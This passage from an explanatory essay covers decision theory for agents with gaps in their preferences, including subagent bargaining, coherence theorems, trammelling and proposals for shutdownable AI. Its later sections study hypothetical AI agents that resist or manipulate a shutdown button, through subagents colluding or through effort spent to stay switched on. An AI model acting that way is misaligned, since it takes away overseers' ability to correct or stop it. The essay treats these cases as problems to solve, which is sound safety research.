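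In this case, nothing John and David could do with these pizzas would look better to both of them than keeping their vetoes. When they start with mushroom, they keep it, which suits John, who thinks this start is likely. When they start with anchovy, they keep that, which suits David, who thinks that start is even more likely. But no fixed ranking of toppings fits what they do, because it would have to put mushroom at least as high as anchovy, anchovy at least as high as pepperoni, and pepperoni above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their contract can fail when beliefs differ. They suggest that bets or insurance might solve this, but John and David would need something else to bet with, such as money.

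In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the economist Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem fails badly in such cases. He used the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, where each person's choices reveal both probabilities and utilities. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* has a sharper version for two people. Suppose they have different probabilities, and neither's utility function is a rescaled copy of the other's or of its reverse. Suppose also that the group has one probability distribution and one utility function. If the group always shares their unanimous strict preferences, its probabilities and utilities must both match those of the same person, who is then a dictator. If it must also favour an option whenever one of them prefers it and the other is indifferent, no such group preferences exist.

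This impossibility, like Seidenfeld and colleagues' theorem that no compromise is possible between two such people, arises because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. So for each state of the world, the group's probability times its utility must equal the weighted sum of the two members' products. If the two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no single product equals that sum for every state and outcome unless one of the weights is zero. Letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world also removes the problem here, but Mongin points out that the group's choices then no longer reveal its probabilities.

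Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the dilemma as a conflict between respecting the members' preferences over gambles, which depend on their beliefs, and respecting their preferences over final outcomes while the group judges the gambles itself. The group can do both if its members share the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the weighted sum by requiring the group to respect unanimity in fewer cases, essentially those in which the members agree about the probabilities. The group's utilities and probabilities are then each a weighted sum of the members'.

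### Weights that move

Critch, who works on AI safety, instead respects the members' own beliefs. Two players build a machine to act for both of them, and they want a policy that can't be improved for one without making it worse for the other. For example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see it as green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

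No machine that puts fixed weights on their utilities can do this. If the weights are fairly even, it splits the cake whatever the colour, and if they are lopsided, it favours the same person each time. Critch proves that every such machine leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27. The best policies instead maximize, at each step,

w1 × P1 × E1 + w2 × P2 × E2.

Here w1 is Alice's starting weight, P1 is the probability, under her beliefs, of what the machine has observed so far, and E1 is the utility she would now expect under those beliefs. The other three terms are the same quantities for Bob. If their starting weights are equal and the robot sees red, Alice's utility counts for 0.9 and Bob's for 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. When the players have the same beliefs, P1 and P2 are always equal, so the weights never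 change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the machine to someone holding the stakes of a bet. Two people may have no use for knowing what year a singer was born, but once they have bet $100 on it, whoever holds the money has to care about the answer. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets in the same way.

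The formula also explains the pizza case. Say David starts with a weight of 2/3 and John with 1/3. If they find they have mushroom, which David thought unlikely, his weight falls to 2/7, and keeping the mushroom gives the higher weighted sum. If they find they have anchovy, his weight rises to 18/23, and keeping the anchovy gives the higher sum. So the vetoes, which looked wasteful when the two agreed about the odds, are now an optimal policy.

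Whether an agent like this has a single utility function depends on what the function may cover. Critch shows that its policy is the best one for a single agent in an imaginary world where a hidden coin toss decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utilities are worth pursuing. Described this way, the agent maximizes one expected utility, but it treats evidence about cakes as evidence about what matters, which most philosophers would call a confusion. Critch suggests that people whose minds worked this way might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions. If an observer fitted a fixed reward to such a person's choices, her values would seem to drift, even though the bargain behind them had not changed.

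Critch's theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A person who learns that someone else has seen more evidence should normally change her mind, and she might trade some control over the machine for that information. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so a machine that serves one player and ignores the other satisfies it. Critch lists other unsolved problems, including how to guarantee each player at least what she could get without a deal and how to stop players from misreporting their beliefs and wishes. Subagents that bargained inside one mind would face the same problems.

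### Coalitions that stay coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, doubts that a single utility function is the natural end point. *Coalitional agency* starts from three assumptions. The first is that an agent's goals act as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. The second is that these subagents bargain with another goal, which is to make the whole system simpler and more consistent. The third is that outside pressures affect the subagents' bargaining positions without dictating the result. Under these assumptions, a goal that secured its influence early can keep it after other goals have become far more sophisticated. Ngo gives the example of childhood goals that still affect an adult's behaviour.

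Ngo, too, asks what would make agreements inside a mind binding. Later versions of an agent may face heavy pressure to break promises made by earlier, less capable versions. One possible answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now, so self-trust may benefit every version. Ngo treats this as a research question, not a result.

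In 2025 Ngo developed the idea with another cake example. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them, unless the weights make every division equally good, in which case the slightest bribe would decide the outcome. Ngo proposes that subagents should instead agree on a decision procedure in which nobody gains by lying. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut it and the other choose. A procedure also covers situations that the subagents did not foresee when they agreed to it.

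One reader replied that the indifferent maximizer is a good deal for both, because it can give each cake to whoever is easier to supply, so each expects more cake than from an even split. Ngo answered that each would then exaggerate how hard they were to supply, and that whoever learned that no more cake was coming would abandon the agreement. The reader is right about ideal bargainers who can bind themselves, but Ngo's worry applies to all others. Wentworth and Lorell's argument has roughly the same limit, since their contract improves on the vetoes only if the subagents can write it easily and can't break it.

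Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove theorems about when subagents gain by combining. In their model an agent is a probability distribution that gives every outcome in a finite set a nonzero probability. The distribution describes both what the agent predicts and what it tries to bring about. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Developers likewise train language models to give high log-probability to the text they see.

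To combine agents by logarithmic pooling, raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. The weights are positive and also add up to 1. In terms of logarithms this is a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. An agent benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove the following:

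- With two possible outcomes, if two agents have different distributions, no choice of weights leaves both at least as well off and one of them better off.
- With three or more outcomes, and any number of agents from two upwards, there are distributions and weights for which every agent is strictly better off.
- If the group instead takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, which is called linear pooling, it can never leave all of them at least as well off and one better off, however many outcomes there are.
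- For any number of agents from two upwards, there are distributions, none of them uniform, that leave at least one agent strictly worse off under every choice of weights in the logarithmic pool.
- If a distribution is the logarithmic pool of agents who all strictly benefit, so is every distribution close enough to it.

When there are two outcomes, the pool's probability for each lies between the two agents' probabilities. An agent that gives an outcome 80 percent would gain if it became more likely, so pooling with an agent that gives it 60 percent makes the 80 percent agent worse off. If the agents are on opposite sides of 50 percent, each would gain if the probability moved further from the other's, so pooling makes both worse off.

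With three outcomes, two agents can both gain by pooling their probabilities if they agree on a favourite. Suppose one agent gives 80 percent to the seaside town, 19 percent to the cabin and 1 percent to the festival, and the other swaps the last two figures. With equal weights, their pool gives about 90 percent to the town and 5 percent to each of the others, and each agent's expected welfare rises from about -0.54 to -0.51. A plain average of their probabilities would give 80 percent to the town and 10 percent to each of the others, and each agent's expected welfare would fall to about -0.81.

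Lee and colleagues measure gains against what each agent would do alone, whereas John and David measure the gains from a contract against the committee the agents already belong to. The theorems therefore leave open whether members would sign away their vetoes. They show that sometimes no weights suit every member, even when the members combine in the most favourable way considered.

Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, joining a company might be good for a person as a whole but bad for the part of her that wants to sleep, and she wouldn't join if that part had a veto.

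Their model also allows far more subagents than we would expect a mind to have. They prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct agents, from two up. They don't claim that these components correspond to identifiable circuits or personas inside a trained network.

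## The argument that gaps can be kept without loss

A committee of two subagents with vetoes can end up with mushroom pizza when both would prefer pepperoni. The case for a contract between subagents starts from this loss. Thornley blames the veto rule, and thinks an agent with a better rule could keep its preferential gaps and lose nothing. He first had to address a belief, common among writers on AI risk for about fifteen years, that mathematicians had already proved this impossible.

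### What the theorems prove

"Coherence theorems" are supposed to show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. If that were true and very capable AI systems avoided dominated strategies, those systems would behave like expected-utility maximizers. In 2023 Thornley reviewed the results usually cited as coherence theorems and argued that no such theorems exist.

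| Result | What it proves | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem, and Bolker and Jeffrey's | Similar equivalences for an agent whose probabilities are not given in advance | They don't mention dominated strategies |
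| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss | They don't constrain preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

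The complete class theorem comes closest to ruling out gaps, but its assumptions exclude agents that have them. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which overlooked completeness and assumed that preferences without loops must form a full ranking. The pizza eater who can't rank pepperoni against mushroom has no full ranking, even though their preferences contain no loops.

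One critic answered that some theorems are at least relevant to whether an agent is coherent, and Thornley didn't dispute it. He claims, correctly, that no theorem proves that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Money-pump arguments are meant to prove this, but they rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thornley doubts one of them, that an agent with gaps will ignore the options it has already turned down.

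### Remembering what one has turned down

He proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have turned down. Suppose the patient gives up treatment A for treatment B, and the clinic then offers her A-, which is A with a $100 fee. She has no preference between B and A-, but she keeps B because she has turned down A and likes A- less than A.

Following the policy never requires her to act against a preference. Thornley's proof of this assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what she will be offered, and that she can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

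1. She knew that turning down X would lead to Y or Z. She wouldn't have done it if she preferred X to both.
2. The policy could force her to act against a preference only by ruling out the better of the two. Suppose she prefers Y to Z, and the policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, she then prefers X to Z as well. So she prefers X to both, which contradicts line 1.

The proof extends to longer menus. If the policy allows one option and she prefers another on the menu, the policy must allow the second too. Otherwise she would have turned down something she prefers to the second, and so also to the first, and the policy would have ruled out the first. Starting from any allowed option and repeating this step, she reaches an allowed option to which she prefers nothing else on the menu.

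The policy also means that the patient no longer has to accept the first offer and pay $100 in Gustafsson's longer pump, which has four offers. At offer 4 she has already turned down B for free, so she won't take B with a fee, and she gets A for free. At offer 2 she has turned down A with a $100 fee, so she won't pay $200. Thornley wrote that the policy protects an agent from every money pump against completeness, but that is slightly too strong, because the policy only takes into account options she has already turned down. If she expects to choose B at offer 3, she has a gap between B and A with a $100 fee, so she may still pay the fee.

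### The caprice rule

Thornley supplied the missing half in his reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Under his caprice rule, an agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects any sequence if another available one ends in a result at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. Refusing all four offers gives the patient A for free, so the rule forbids her to pay $100 for it.

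The rule also solves the pizza problem without a contract. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom for both, so they can't keep the mushroom. They may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni.

Thornley took the name from a rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions instead of several utility functions. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson argued that every earlier proposal for such agents was incoherent and offered a more modest one.

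Economists had also defended agents with gaps in their preferences. Behavioural economists often explain a person's attachment to what she has by assuming that her preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this assumption makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves her better or worse off. He shows that unchanging, incomplete preferences can explain the same attachment.

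### When the agent doesn't know what it will be offered

Wentworth objected that an agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. John and David must decide about anchovy before they learn whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley answers by treating each plan as a lottery. One such plan is to swap mushroom for anchovy and then take pepperoni if someone offers it.

| Chance of a pepperoni offer | David expects | John expects |
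|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Keep mushroom instead | 1 | 2 |

At 60 percent, the plan is better for both of them, so the caprice rule forbids keeping the mushroom. At 40 percent, which is below the threshold of 50 percent, John does worse under the plan, so they have a gap and may either keep the mushroom or follow the plan.

A critic replied that keeping the mushroom is a mistake even below the threshold. If no offer comes, the pair have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and if one does come, swapping would have got them pepperoni. The critic concluded that keeping the mushroom is never better and sometimes worse. But this argument treats a gap as a tie. It implies that they should swap even if the chance of an offer were 1 percent, which would lower John's expected utility from 2 to 1.02.

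Wentworth and Lorell also had a fallback, in which a designer or training process looks ahead and shapes an agent that doesn't look ahead itself. Thornley answers that completing the agent's preferences may not help even then. For example, there may be two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, an improved version of A, and choosing A leads to no further offer. In the second, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, and choosing B leads to no further offer. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 - p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Giving the agent a firm preference for A or B would change only p, so it wouldn't make a missed improvement any less likely.

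If the first situation comes up 60 percent of the time, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement the other 40 percent. To do better, the designer has to build an agent that looks ahead, and such an agent can use the caprice rule.

### Strong maximality

The caprice rule takes for granted that an agent may choose anything that nothing else on the menu beats. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, thinks that this standard, which he calls maximality, lets in too much. He compares three rules:

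- Optimality: choose an option only if you like it at least as much as everything else on the menu.
- Maximality: choose an option only if you prefer nothing else on the menu to it.
- Strong maximality: choose an option only if you prefer nothing on the menu to it, or to anything on the menu that ties with it, directly or through a chain of ties.

His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges:

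| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and they are level in English. Bob and Carol tie, because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked.

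Suppose she has one prize to give. Optimality doesn't allow her to give it to any of the students, since none ranks at least as high as both of the others. Maximality allows her to give it to Ann or Carol. Strong maximality allows only Ann, because Bob ranks below Ann and Carol ties with Bob. Bradley's reason is that options that tie should be either all allowed or all ruled out.

The teacher's ranking is not transitive. Transitivity would make her put Ann above Carol, and Bradley thinks the marks don't oblige her to. He instead requires a weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last must not be strictly better than the first. With finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition. The preferences also have a completion if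 and only if they meet it.

The example is open to doubt, because it seems just as natural for the teacher to leave Bob and Carol unranked as well, which would make her ranking transitive. Bradley proves that strong maximality and maximality allow exactly the same choices when a ranking is transitive, so the two rules agree for the patient.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality applies to a single menu, and it doesn't protect the patient from the clinic, because once she has given up A, the menu contains B and A-, and both are strongly maximal. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends it to a series of choices with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to her and keeps those that are strongly maximal. She then drops any plan that was strictly worse than another when both were open, and she may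 follow any that remain.

| Point | Plans still open | Strongly maximal | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first choice | A, B, A- | A, B | A, B |
| After giving up A | B, A- | B, A- | B |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on her, and opportunistic if no money pump, forcing or non-forcing, works on her. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The conditions for being opportunistic depend on how the agent plans.

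A myopic agent considers only the choice in front of her. If she meets Suzumura's condition and uses plain strong maximality, her preferences can't force her into a sure loss when there is no risk. She may still end up with one, as the patient can in Chang's two-step pump.

A naive agent chooses the plan that is best from her current position and may reconsider at every step. If she follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and there is no risk, a plan she accepts now stays acceptable, and she never comes to accept one that she would have rejected earlier. She can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. These results also hold under risk if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.

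A sophisticated agent predicts her own later choices and reasons backward from them. Gaps make this hard, because she can't predict a choice that her preferences leave open. The standard remedy is to split the problem into cases, one for each choice she might make later, solve each case, and pick the best solution. This can fail with plain strong maximality. Suppose she prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't rank X against Z. Her preferences meet Suzumura's condition but aren't transitive. She can take Z now or go on to a choice between X and Y. She predicts that she would choose X, which she can't rank against Z, so she may take Z, although she could have had Y, which she prefers to Z.

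A sophisticated agent who follows Dynamic Strong Maximality always reaches a strongly maximal outcome. Petersen proves that this also holds under risk, including when the probabilities depend on her plans, as when someone who can predict her choices decides what to offer her.

A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if she later prefers to depart from it. She never ends up with a plan that looked worse at the outset, so the result follows from the definition. Of the four, only she may have to act against her preferences.

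### What the results assume

Although the representation theorem that Petersen borrows from Bradley allows sets of probabilities too, the theorems give the agent a single probability for each event, so they don't cover someone who is undecided both about the chance of rain and about how much she would like a bicycle. They also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that she knows the whole tree of possible choices and chance events.

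The last assumption is the most demanding. Suppose an agent can take A or give it up, and believes that giving it up leads only to B. She takes A, then learns that giving it up would have led to a choice between B and A+. She has done worse than she could have. But an agent with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could have made the same choice, so the loss comes from the mistaken belief.

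Petersen extends the rule to cover such surprises, so that an agent never takes something if she knew she could have had something better. The original rule is enough if the surprise adds no new outcomes. If it does add new outcomes, the guarantee that gaps cause no extra loss requires transitive preferences.

### What it costs to remember

An agent that follows either rule must keep a record of the options it has turned down, which a maximizer of one utility function doesn't need. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can forget any refused option that is worse than another refused option, because the better one rules out everything the worse one would. But a patient who forgets the offer of A may well pay $100 to get it back.

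Dynamic Strong Maximality relies on memory, so it also violates Gustafsson's premise that only what an agent can still reach should affect what is rational. It treats B and A- differently only because of an offer that is no longer available. *Money-Pump Arguments* finds serious problems with being resolute, but agents who use memory only to choose between options they don't rank avoid the worst of them, because they never act against a preference.

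Gustafsson also objects that such an agent cares about sunk costs. This objection is weaker if caring about them can be reasonable for someone with gaps in their preferences. *Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, argues that rational choice with incomplete preferences helps explain the sunk cost effect and people's attachment to the status quo.

An artificial agent that is irrational by Gustafsson's standard may still lose nothing. To expect its preferences to become complete, we would need a reason to think that it couldn't keep the record or wouldn't use it.

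### A simpler agent that does as well

Another critic of Thornley grants that all this works but asks what it is for. He thinks that for any capable agent with gaps, we can easily construct a similarly powerful one with complete preferences, which will often be simpler. This is easy if a finite set of utility functions represents the agent, because the new agent can maximize their sum. A plan that is at least as good as another on every function and better on at least one has a higher sum, so the new agent never follows a dominated plan. It also needs no special rule and no record.

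This is a good reason not to expect gaps to make an agent more successful by its own standards. But the two agents behave differently. With equal weights, the pizza committee would always trade anchovy for pepperoni and would pay a little to do so, whereas a committee using the caprice rule is free to keep the anchovy. Someone who wants an agent because of what its gaps allow it to do, or who wants to act for a person with gaps, can't substitute one for the other.

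### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

All these rules protect an agent from losses it may never face. The philosopher Adam Bales emphasized this in a 2023 critique of the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because agents that don't can be exploited.

He begins with continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The closest example is an agent who pays a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some disaster, and would still pay a penny if the chance were 1 percent, 0.1 percent, and so on. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

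Money pumps exist for agents that violate the other axioms, but they require an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to profit from them, and has the right goods to trade. Anyone that determined could usually use fraud, threats or better information instead, which also work on expected-utility maximizers.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could spend the same effort making the system better at something else, such as reasoning about financial markets. And an agent that distinguishes very many possible situations cannot feasibly compute exactly the choices that expected-utility theory prescribes.

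Bales points out that companies survive fierce competition even though many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the kind of loop that cost the candidate for a professorship $60. Since companies that decide this way survive, either nobody is in a position to money-pump them, or voting is worth the risk.

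He concludes that competition and development will probably push AI systems part of the way towards expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This weakens the pressure to eliminate gaps and, equally, the pressure to adopt a rule like Petersen's. A system might have gaps, follow no careful rule about them, and occasionally lose something it could have kept.

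### Whether a useful agent must be a maximizer

Bales's last objection is that we can't predict anything about a system just by calling it an expected-utility maximizer. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, for example one that gives a positive score to each thing the system does and zero to everything else. The claim helps us predict behaviour only if we limit what the function can be about.

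Some writers returned to this point in 2026 with the example of a trading program that copies a ruthless profit-seeker's move when it is legal and otherwise makes no trade. The program maximizes a utility function that scores its actions, and nobody can exploit it with a money pump, yet it doesn't break the law for profit. On this view, the useful question is how hard such systems are to train. For instance, a trade's profit is known within a day, but a court may take years to rule on whether the trade was legal.

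Thornley has a more specific reason for wanting gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. The theorem has six conditions, including transitivity, reasoning backward, and not caring about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button is unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what it expects if the button is pressed will reliably press it. To leave the button alone in many situations, the agent must have neither preference in any of them, and only a gap, unlike indifference, survives small changes in what it expects.

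In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long before shutdown. He argues that such agents can still be useful because they can rank everything they might achieve in a given length of time.

Thorstad doubts that the proposal is needed. He suggests that an agent might have preferences that depend on being asked, like his dog, which wants to eat things off the pavement but drops them on request. He also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and that we need better evidence of how far AI systems resist shutdown before we can tell whether that loss is justified. Petersen's theorems can't settle this disagreement because they define loss by the agent's own preferences. An agent that doesn't mind when it stops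 may leave its users' work unfinished without any loss in that sense.

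## Whether an agent that avoids losses ends up completing its preferences

The rules that protect an agent with gaps in its preferences from losses work by narrowing its later choices. Once the patient has given up treatment A, Dynamic Strong Maximality makes her take treatment B over A-, which is A with a $100 fee. If the clinic had offered her only B and A- at the start, she could have taken either. Now she will always take B, just as a patient who preferred B to A- would.

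Each time an agent turns down an option, the rule excludes everything worse than that option. After enough refusals, the rule might leave only one option in almost every choice the agent meets. In this process, which alignment researchers call trammelling, an agent with gaps in its preferences comes to behave as if it had one complete ordering. If trammelling were complete, capable agents would look like maximizers of one utility function even without a contract between subagents, and a value learner would find no gaps in their preferences.

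### Choosing a plan and choosing an ordering

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen to an agent that knows the whole tree of choices. He separates what an agent's preferences allow from what they require and from what the agent does. Before her first choice, the patient may aim for A or for B. She may never aim for A-, because she could have A. If she gives up A and later refuses A-, she is carrying out a plan that her preferences allowed from the start. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay to water.

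Wentworth replied in the discussion under the article that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment. On his reading, the agent somehow picks one of the allowed plans when it starts, and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody knows beforehand which complete preferences those will be, but he doesn't see why that avoids the problem.

Petersen answered that a complete ordering has to fit everything the agent might do from the same starting point. Suppose the patient chooses among A, B and A+, which is A with a $100 rebate. She may take A+ or B. A complete ordering allows exactly those two choices only if she is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A. If she is instead offered A+, B and B+, which is B with a $100 rebate, that ordering puts B+ first, so she would always take it. In fact she may take A+.

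Each of them is right about a different kind of evidence. If you watch the patient once, from her first choice to her last, you can find a complete ordering that fits her choices. To find the gap in her preferences, you would have to start her many times from the same point, with no memory of the earlier runs, and see that she doesn't always end up in the same place. Researchers can do that with an artificial agent, but a value learner that follows one person through one life can't.

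Another commenter described a case in which the rule forces the first step. The patient can keep A, or swap it for B and later swap B for A+. She may not keep A, because A+ is better and within reach, so she must take B, although she doesn't rank B against A. If B stood for a state in which someone has pressed an AI's shutdown button, and A and A+ for states in which nobody has, the AI would be moving between pressed and unpressed states to reach a better one. Petersen pointed out that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B, so no gap in its preferences between final outcomes has closed. That is true, but someone relying on the button would still have reason to worry about the AI moving between these states.

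### Offers the agent did not foresee

The argument about known decision trees doesn't cover an agent that receives an offer it had never considered. Petersen proves theorems for that case, but they all leave out chance events.

If the surprise adds no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. Suppose the patient turns down A at one clinic to go to another, which she thinks offers only B, and finds that it offers A as well. She has passed up nothing better than A or B, so she may still take either. This holds in general because an option the rule allows on a large menu remains allowed on any smaller menu that includes it.

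New outcomes can produce trammelling. Suppose instead that the second clinic turns out to offer B and A-. She had never considered A-, but she knowingly gave up something better than it, so the extended version of the rule makes her take B. In the known tree, A- was never a permissible goal. Here she faces a new choice between two options she can't rank, and the rule decides it based on what she gave up earlier.

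Petersen then shows that the damage has a limit:

1. Assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. If it can't rank two options, and no outcome at all is better than either, then the choice between them stays open whatever surprises have come before. The rule could exclude one of them only because the agent had passed up something better, and nothing better exists.
2. Assume also that the outcomes sort into groups, such that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same group and no two from different groups.
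3. The best outcome in each group then meets the condition in line 1. So there are at least as many outcomes among which the choice always stays open as there are groups.

If one group contains A+, A and A-, and another contains B+, B and B-, the agent can always choose freely between A+ and B+, but it may lose its freedom to choose between A- and B.

The sorting in line 2 is a strong assumption. The patient's preferences don't satisfy it, because she can rank both A and B against A with a million-dollar fee but can't rank them against each other. Line 1 still applies to her, but it protects only the choice between options that nothing beats, and an agent may rarely be offered those. If she gives up A and is then offered only choices between B and worse versions of A, she will take B each time, and the gap between A and B will never appear in her choices. Petersen concludes that full completion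 won't occur, and that the useful question is whether gaps disappear "in a way that matters".

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Losing gaps would matter a great deal for Thornley's proposal to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a course of events up to shutdown. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. These preferences fall into separate groups, one for each length, so Petersen's bound fits them better than it fits the patient's. If trammelling closed the gaps between lengths, Thornley's theorem would apply to the agent again, and the agent would have a reason to prevent or seek shutdown.

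Wentworth pictured the agent as a committee of two and thought the danger would come from a bargain between its members. One member wants the button pressed, the other wants it unpressed, and each cares how well things go only if it gets its wish. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two cases, and in each someone will press the button half the time unless the agent interferes.

| Case | Score if pressed | Score if unpressed |
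|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, each member expects 2.75. If it prevents the button from being pressed in case 1 and presses it itself in case 2, each expects 5. Both members gain, so a committee that plans ahead will manipulate the button in both cases. Petersen called such collusion the major initial hurdle to building such an agent out of subagents, but thought that it need not affect a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Petersen added that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to stop the agent from interfering.

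Preferential gaps alone do not stop an agent from spending effort to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent is writing a legal brief that will be scored from 0 to 10. If it does nothing, it has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a brief worth 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a brief worth 9. If it spends effort on staying switched on, the odds become 25 and 75 percent, but the brief will be worth only 1 or 7. The effort raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so it has the higher expected utility if utility equals the score. A second utility function subtracts 11 points whenever shutdown is late, and so ranks every early shutdown above every late one. On that function, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1.25 and the effort has -2.75. An agent represented by a set containing both functions has a preferential gap between the two options, and Dynamic Strong Maximality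 would allow it to spend the effort.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, add premises that would make the agent refuse:

1. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a lottery over short trajectories and a lottery over long ones. This follows from negative dominance, the principle that the holidaymaker broke when she preferred a coin flip to the seaside town.
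2. If an agent has no preference between two lotteries, it will prefer not to pay for shifting probability from one to the other.
3. Resisting shutdown costs something. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that goes at least as well at each length and better at one or more of them.
4. An agent never chooses an option if it prefers another on the menu. So it never resists.

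To defend the second premise, they compare an agent that violates it to someone who freely chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They call an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. Under some further conditions, Thornley derives the stronger result that the agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. In the example of the brief, the total is 12 for doing nothing and 8 for making the effort. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will stop.

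This protects the button when the agent considers one case at a time, but it is less clear that it would stop Wentworth's bargain. An agent that chose a single policy for both of his cases in advance would see that someone presses the button half the time under either policy, and that interfering gives a better result at each length. A neutral agent would therefore prefer to interfere, even if it had to give something up to do so. The agent's safety therefore depends on whether it plans before or after it learns which case it is in.

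### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under POST, they therefore aim to train an agent that picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps, unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The agent plays the same grid many times and earns, for a coin of value c,

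λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

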